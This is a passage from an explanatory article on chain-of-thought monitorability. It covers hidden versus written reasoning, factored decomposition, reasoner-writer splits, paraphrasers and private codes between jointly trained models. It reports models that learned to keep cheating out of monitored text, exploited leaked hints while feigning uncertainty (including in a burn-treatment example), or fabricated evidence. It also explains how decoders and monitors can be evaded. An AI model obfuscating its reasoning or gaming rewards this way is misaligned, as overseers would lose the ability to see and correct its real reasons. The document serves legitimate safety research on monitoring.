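Hidden reasoning has not yet consistently matched written reasoning as models grow. In Ouali and colleagues' comparison, the best hidden method trailed written reasoning by 3.4 points with a 1-billion-parameter model and by 6.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. On the same arithmetic test, Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 50.4% with Coconut and 62.1% with CODI, below the 72.4% that the 3-billion-parameter model reached with written reasoning. Because the training differed, these results don't isolate the effect of scale, but they give developers little reason yet to abandon written reasoning.

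The evidence from larger models doesn't show whether hidden states stay readable when a model reasons through thousands of them in a row, because it comes from different designs. DiffusionGemma returns to text after every canvas. Claude Opus 4.6 reasons in writing, and a decoder reads its internal vectors. GPT-6 Astra shows that a looped model can go through extensive RL, but it also produces tokens between its loops.

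Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of outcome-based RL could make a model's hidden states much more opaque. DiffusionGemma's vectors are readable partly because its architecture builds them from word embeddings, and the vectors of a model without this constraint might not stay readable.

FLaRe provides a small preview of what training on answers can do. In its last stage, the model trains on new questions that come with answers but no worked solutions. It generates hidden states, keeps those that decode to the right answer, and learns to produce more like them. A separate loss trains it to answer correctly from its own hidden states. This isn't RL, but the supervision also comes only from final answers:

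| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Decoded text has all reference results in order | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Answer follows inserted reasoning, when the model can solve both versions | 91.4% | 76.1% |
| Correct answers with another question's hidden states | 5.9% | 21.6% |

The decoded text improved, but the answers came to depend less on the hidden states it was decoded from. A developer who tracked only the text's quality would have concluded that the model was becoming easier to monitor.

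Training hidden states to match written steps could counteract this, but only where such steps exist. Wei and colleagues, like Piao and Park, take them from solved problems. In RL on harder problems, however, a model may find methods that nobody has written down. A frozen text-only model could supply steps only for problems it can solve itself.

Penalising a model for what the decoder reveals would be riskier still. Baker and colleagues' model learned to keep its cheating out of the text a monitor read. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the decoder has learned to interpret only some of what they can represent. The purchasing assistant could therefore produce a vector that decodes as "faster delivery" while keeping the manager's preference in a part the decoder ignores. Even without a penalty, the decoder can omit that preference if its training teaches it to write the expected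 explanation whatever else the vector contains.

A developer who uses a decoder during training should therefore use a different decoder to monitor the model, and repeat the editing tests as training continues. If edits to the hidden reasoning stop changing the answers as expected, the decoded text is no longer a reliable guide to the model's behaviour, even if it looks sensible.

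## Dividing reasoning among separate models

In the hybrid designs, one network produces both the hidden and the written reasoning, so it is hard to tell which one its answer depends on. Another approach divides the work among models, or separate runs of one model, that can exchange only text. A monitor can then read everything that passes between them, although each can still do hidden reasoning within its own part.

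Developers can divide the work in two ways. In factored reasoning, a model breaks a question into sub-questions, and separate runs answer them, each given only its own sub-question. This is meant to keep anything else in the original question from influencing the intermediate answers. In a reasoner-writer split, one model reasons and a second, with its own weights, writes what the user sees. This is meant to keep training on the answers from changing the reasoning.

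### Factored cognition and thinking out loud

Factored reasoning began as an idea about people. *Factored Cognition*, a project from around 2018 by the nonprofit Ought, asks whether a group can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from members who don't know the whole problem. Its thought experiment gives someone 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 fast copies of themselves to help. If each copy can also call on 100 copies, the group might answer questions far beyond any one member. Ought wanted to record how people reason in small steps so that a machine learning system could imitate the steps and repeat them at scale. In a 2020 experiment, participants judged single steps of arguments about film reviews without seeing the review or the other steps. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by spotting implausible steps.

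Externalized reasoning oversight, a later research agenda, was about language models from the start. The model would write out its reasoning, and overseers would read it to catch deception or power-seeking before the model acted. This required tests of whether the written reasoning drives the answer, models that pass those tests, and tools to read the reasoning. Factored cognition seemed a good way to build such models, because a step that receives only what earlier steps wrote for it can't rely on anything they left out. Early critics pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to explain, and that training on correct conclusions would push the reasoning away from ordinary language.

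### One question in three formats

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested the idea at Anthropic on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. One of their questions asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model can handle it in three formats:

- In a plain chain of thought, the model writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then chooses "yes".
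- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes the sub-question "When was the band The Shins formed?" and answers it, then does the same for Paramore. It then chooses "yes", with the whole text in view throughout.
- In factored decomposition, it first writes a list of sub-questions. One fresh run sees only the question about The Shins and answers 1996, and another sees only the question about Paramore and answers 2004. The model can then ask follow-up questions that include these answers. Once it signals that it has enough, a final run reads the original question and all the sub-answers, and chooses "yes".

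Suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is no." In the first two formats, the model reads this before recalling the dates, and it may get one wrong in a way that supports the user's answer. In the third, the runs that supply the dates don't receive the remark.

The researchers measured accuracy on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four test sets, and tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake into it, or adding a misleading influence to the prompt. In the samples they read, the reasoning never mentioned that influence, so a drop in accuracy points to a cause that the reasoning left out.

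| Measure | Plain chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake (higher is better) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
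| Change in accuracy when "A" is the answer to every example in the prompt | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Decomposition in one context made the answer depend more on the written steps, but this format was the most easily swayed by the user's suggestion. Separate contexts therefore seem to protect against bias, while the question-and-answer format alone does not. Even the factored version, which uses separate contexts, lost 9.2 points, probably because the runs that write the sub-questions and choose the final answer still see the suggestion.

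Even with this improvement, much of the reasoning doesn't affect the model's answer. More than two thirds of the inserted mistakes should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only a third of the factored answers changed.

Factored decomposition made the reasoning more legible but moderately reduced accuracy compared with a plain chain of thought. With worked examples in the prompt but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. A plain chain of thought raised that score by 6.3 points, while factored decomposition raised it by 2.1. On elementary science questions, the model scored 85.7% with factored decomposition, below the 88.0% it scored without written reasoning. All of these results come from prompting a single model, so they don't show how the method would hold up under RL.

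### When the sub-questions don't carry the whole load

Factored reasoning can still hide the real reason for a decision. The run that divides up the purchasing assistant's task has the remark about the manager in its input, so it might produce a sub-question about which supplier delivers sooner but none about which is cheaper. Every sub-answer would be true, but together they would make Northfield look like the better choice. The final run also has the remark in its input, and it could choose Northfield whatever the sub-answers were.

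*Breaking the Chain* (2026) proposes a test for the second problem. A model writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, then makes a decision while it can see both the checklist and the original input. The researchers edit the checklist so that a different decision becomes correct, and check whether the model changes its decision to match. For the purchasing assistant, a tester could change the sub-answer for Easton's total from 780 to 600. If the final run still chose Northfield for no stated reason, it would probably be relying on something other than the sub-answers.

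A developer could also hide the original question from the final run, as the text-only memory designs do. The first run would then have to write instructions for the final one, and it could only pass on the manager's preference by putting it into words, which a monitor might see.

Isolation also removes information that the model needs. In another test by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, users described their opinions before asking a related question. A model that ignored those opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with a plain chain of thought. The researchers don't count this difference as an improvement in honesty. With a plain chain of thought, the model reasoned openly about the user's opinions, and the sub-questions in the factored version probably just left them out. The manager may also have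 a good reason to prefer Northfield, such as a bad experience with Easton, and a run given only the prices would lack that information.

The model also wrote some sub-questions that made no sense without the context, then asked them again without fixing them. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that a 72-billion-parameter open model could usually break questions into usable sub-questions, while weaker models did so less reliably.

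### Delegation in current agents

Developers now divide work this way mostly for performance. *Spine* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex can start child sessions and collect their results, and that Anthropic's Claude Code can call subagents. The main attraction is that each subagent starts with an empty context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model that can call itself this way, with $S$ tokens per context, can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in $S$. A model with a single context would need that context to be exponentially long.

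Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system that stores a long input outside the model's context. The main model writes code to search the input and to call other models on pieces of it. The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code but no sub-calls | With code and sub-calls |
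|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large codebases | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, where the input often didn't fit into GPT-5's context, most of the gain came from handling the input with code. The sub-calls mattered more on the last two, where the model has to read almost every line. They raised the average cost of a counting task from $0.14 with GPT-5 alone to $0.43, but the codebase questions became slightly cheaper. A few runs had trouble finding an answer and cost far more than the average.

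Performance depends heavily on how well the problem is divided. On a set of long reasoning problems, the system raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6% overall and from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess, but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics. With hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0% on mathematics and 65.6% overall. Deeper nesting can also multiply errors. Qwen3-Coder, which often made mistakes in its code, scored 48.0 on the counting task with one level of sub-calls and 26.0 with two.

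These results suggest that dividing the work no longer has to reduce accuracy, as it did in 2023. They don't show that dividing the work makes the reasoning more faithful, since Zhang and colleagues measured performance, not faithfulness. A monitor can use the record of sub-calls to see what the main model requested and received. But a subagent may itself be a reasoning model, with a trace that can drift or mislead like any other.

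The main model often has less information than the monitor. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for online research, the main agent sees only its subagents' reports, not the reasoning behind them. The system therefore requires the reports to link to a source for every important conclusion. This kind of legibility is useful because the main agent or a person can check a claim without trusting the subagent's reasoning.

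*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) comes closer to testing faithfulness. It keeps an agent's task and evidence fixed and changes only the message from another agent, which can be missing, original or reversed. When an agent would have been right without a message, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the audited harmful cases, the agent copied the specific wrong answer from the message.

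Monitoring is easier when agents' answers depend on messages the monitor can read, but this dependence also lets one agent's mistake spread to the next. An agent can guard against this by judging the messages critically. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that coordinate helpers, rewards comparing the helpers' outputs instead of trusting one blindly. But unless the agent writes down why it rejected a report, that judgement is another step the monitor can't see.

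Dividing reasoning among agents doesn't help legibility if they don't communicate in text. Some systems let agents pass each other internal vectors to save time, and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) had to intervene on those messages just to find out whether the receiving agent used their content.

### How a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

The reasoner-writer split addresses a different problem. Suppose a developer penalises the purchasing assistant whenever its reply mentions the manager's preference, but never grades its chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues) describes two ways the penalty can still change the chain of thought.

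Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the replies. As the assistant learns not to mention the manager in its replies, it may also stop mentioning the manager in its reasoning.

Conditional spillover happens because the reply depends on the reasoning before it, so penalizing replies can change the reasoning even if the grader never sees a trace. Suppose half of the traces mention the manager, and the reply mentions the manager 60% of the time after those traces and 10% of the time after the others. If each reply that mentions the manager loses one point, the traces that mention the manager lose 0.6 points on average and the others lose 0.1. The overall average loss is 0.35 points, so traces that don't mention the manager score 0.25 points above average, and RL makes them more common.

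*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* tests how far this effect spreads. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The system prompt told the models to ignore this information, but training rewarded them for using it and penalised them when the summary after their reasoning revealed that they had. The models learned to exploit the leaks without saying so in their reasoning, and did the same on types of question they hadn't trained on.

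In a medical example, a user believed that essential oils were the right treatment for a burn. In its reasoning, the model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid, then chose the essential oils. Other traces contained rambling about the question's wording, or looked entirely normal and never mentioned the leak.

The published graphs show the clearest examples from four training runs, so they may overstate how reliably the effect appears. The questions were also easy enough that the models could exploit the leaks without writing anything down. A model that needs its chain of thought to work out how to cheat would find it harder to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning.

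### Separate weights and targeted rewards

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each kind of spillover. Against parametric spillover, they use two models with separate weights, one for the reasoning and one for the reply. Against conditional spillover, they target the rewards, so that the penalty on the reply affects only the reply. In simplified form, the update follows

$$A_{\text{task}}\,\nabla \log \pi(c, y \mid x) + A_{\text{reply}}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

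where $x$ is the request, $c$ is the chain of thought and $y$ is the reply. $A_{\text{task}}$ is how far the attempt's task score is above the average, and $A_{\text{reply}}$ is the same for the grade on the reply. Each $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the weights that makes the text in brackets more probable. The task score affects both the reasoning and the reply, while the grade on the reply affects only the reply.

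Neither separate weights nor targeted rewards are enough alone. A reasoning model with its own weights would still learn to write traces that lead to acceptable replies if it shared a reward with the model that writes them. If the weights were shared, learning to write a better reply could still change how the model reasons, even with targeted rewards. Drori and colleagues report that their remedies gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training.

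The split can make the reply less honest. If the reasoning model chooses Northfield because of the manager, and the penalty reaches only the writer, the writer may learn to give delivery times as the reason. The user would then see a false reason, while the monitor would still see the real one. This is better than hiding the real reason from both, but the developer still has to use what the monitor finds to correct the reasoning model, ideally without penalising its written reasoning.

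### Adding a paraphraser

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a design with three parts. One model, the Shoggoth, does the reasoning. A paraphraser rewords that reasoning, and a second model, the Face, reads the reworded version and writes the reply. Training can then make the Face polite without pressuring the Shoggoth to make its reasoning look good.

The design includes a paraphraser because two models can develop a private code even if they have separate weights. If information about what the manager wants helps the Face get better grades, the Shoggoth could learn to signal that information. Like any paraphraser, this one would remove a signal carried by word choice but not one carried by the choice of topic.

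abramdemski saw little upside in the proposal because he thought large labs have a strong financial incentive to do little about any worrying reasoning the design reveals. His confidence was very low, and he later updated his view after talking with Kokotajlo. The objection applies to every design that makes reasoning readable, since none can make a company act on what it reads. But the split removes one commercial reason to interfere with the reasoning, because a company can polish what users see without training the model that reasons.

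### Private codes between partners that train together

Joint training is the most serious threat to both kinds of division. If a final reward is used to train both the model that writes a message and the model that reads it, the message only has to be useful to those two models and need not be legible to people. The same is true of messages between a main agent and its subagents, particularly if they share weights.

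*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a version of the game Among Us, where a team of crewmates must discuss what they have seen and vote out a hidden imposter. The researchers rewarded each message according to how much it raised the probability that the other crewmates assigned to the true imposter. If a message raised the sum of those probabilities from 0.9 to 1.5, the speaker earned 0.6.

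When the KL penalty was too weak, the 1.5-billion-parameter models began to output random tokens after a few rounds of training. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during the discussion, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted against the speaker. The crewmates won almost every game this way at first, although the convention conveyed nothing about what they had seen and would have failed against an imposter who knew about it.

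The researchers solved this by freezing one crewmate so that it couldn't learn the new convention. Together with a properly tuned KL penalty, this kept the discussions in English, and the full method won twice as many games as standard RL. However, the crewmates still made up evidence against the imposter because it was persuasive.

A model trained with a single frozen partner can also learn that partner's quirks. Using several partners makes this harder. Suppose an odd phrase raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points with one writer, which happens to interpret it usefully, but lowers it by 10 points with each of three others, which misread it. Training with only the first writer favours the phrase. If training picks one of the four at random each time, the phrase lowers the average chance of success by 2.5 points, so training discourages it.

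Dividing reasoning among separate models helps keep it legible only if the models interpret text differently. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) provide some evidence that separately trained models would. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, five times each with RL and five times with supervised training on written solutions. They then had trained copies of the same model predict each other's final answers from unfinished traces. For Llama and Gemma, the RL copies predicted each other's answers less accurately than the supervised copies did, which suggests that each RL copy drifted in its own direction. Part of the gap probably arises because the supervised copies all imitated the same solutions. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, but it could already solve many of the problems, and most of its gain from RL came from learning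 to stop after its answer.

These results favour partners from separate training runs over copies of the model in training. They are less encouraging for replacing the reader after training, because a new reader may struggle with reasoning that has drifted. As with a new paraphraser, a fall in performance after the replacement would be a useful warning of drift.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that a partner that requires ordinary language always reduces capability, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasons in ordinary English would still count as drifting if it became more certain of the right answers than people are. The theorem also doesn't quantify the reward lost under a given limit, so the loss could be very small.

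Freezing the weights may not stop capable models from developing a private convention, because they can adapt within a conversation. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that frontier agents can settle on one as they interact, without agreeing on a code beforehand. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the reader a fresh context each time, as factored reasoning already does, and by withholding feedback about whether earlier messages worked.

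### What the division costs

Finer division takes more model calls. The question about The Shins needs at least five calls in the factored format, compared with two in either of the others. One of the five is for the model to signal that it has enough information. *Spine* adds that agents often reprocess shared text, because ordinary caching can't reuse the computation when that text follows different openings. With a reasoner-writer split, the developer has to run two models, and the writer has to read the whole chain of thought before starting its reply.

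Divided systems are harder to train, too. When one fails, the developer has to work out whether the main model sent a bad query or a helper returned a bad answer, and a frozen model can't learn to make up for its partner's weaknesses. Some evidence suggests this needn't be a large handicap. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to manage sub-calls using only 1,000 examples, and its performance within their system rose by a median of 28%. They focused on training the main model because a good helper needs roughly the same abilities as any general reasoning model. If that holds for larger systems, developers could use ordinary frozen models as helpers and train only the main model.
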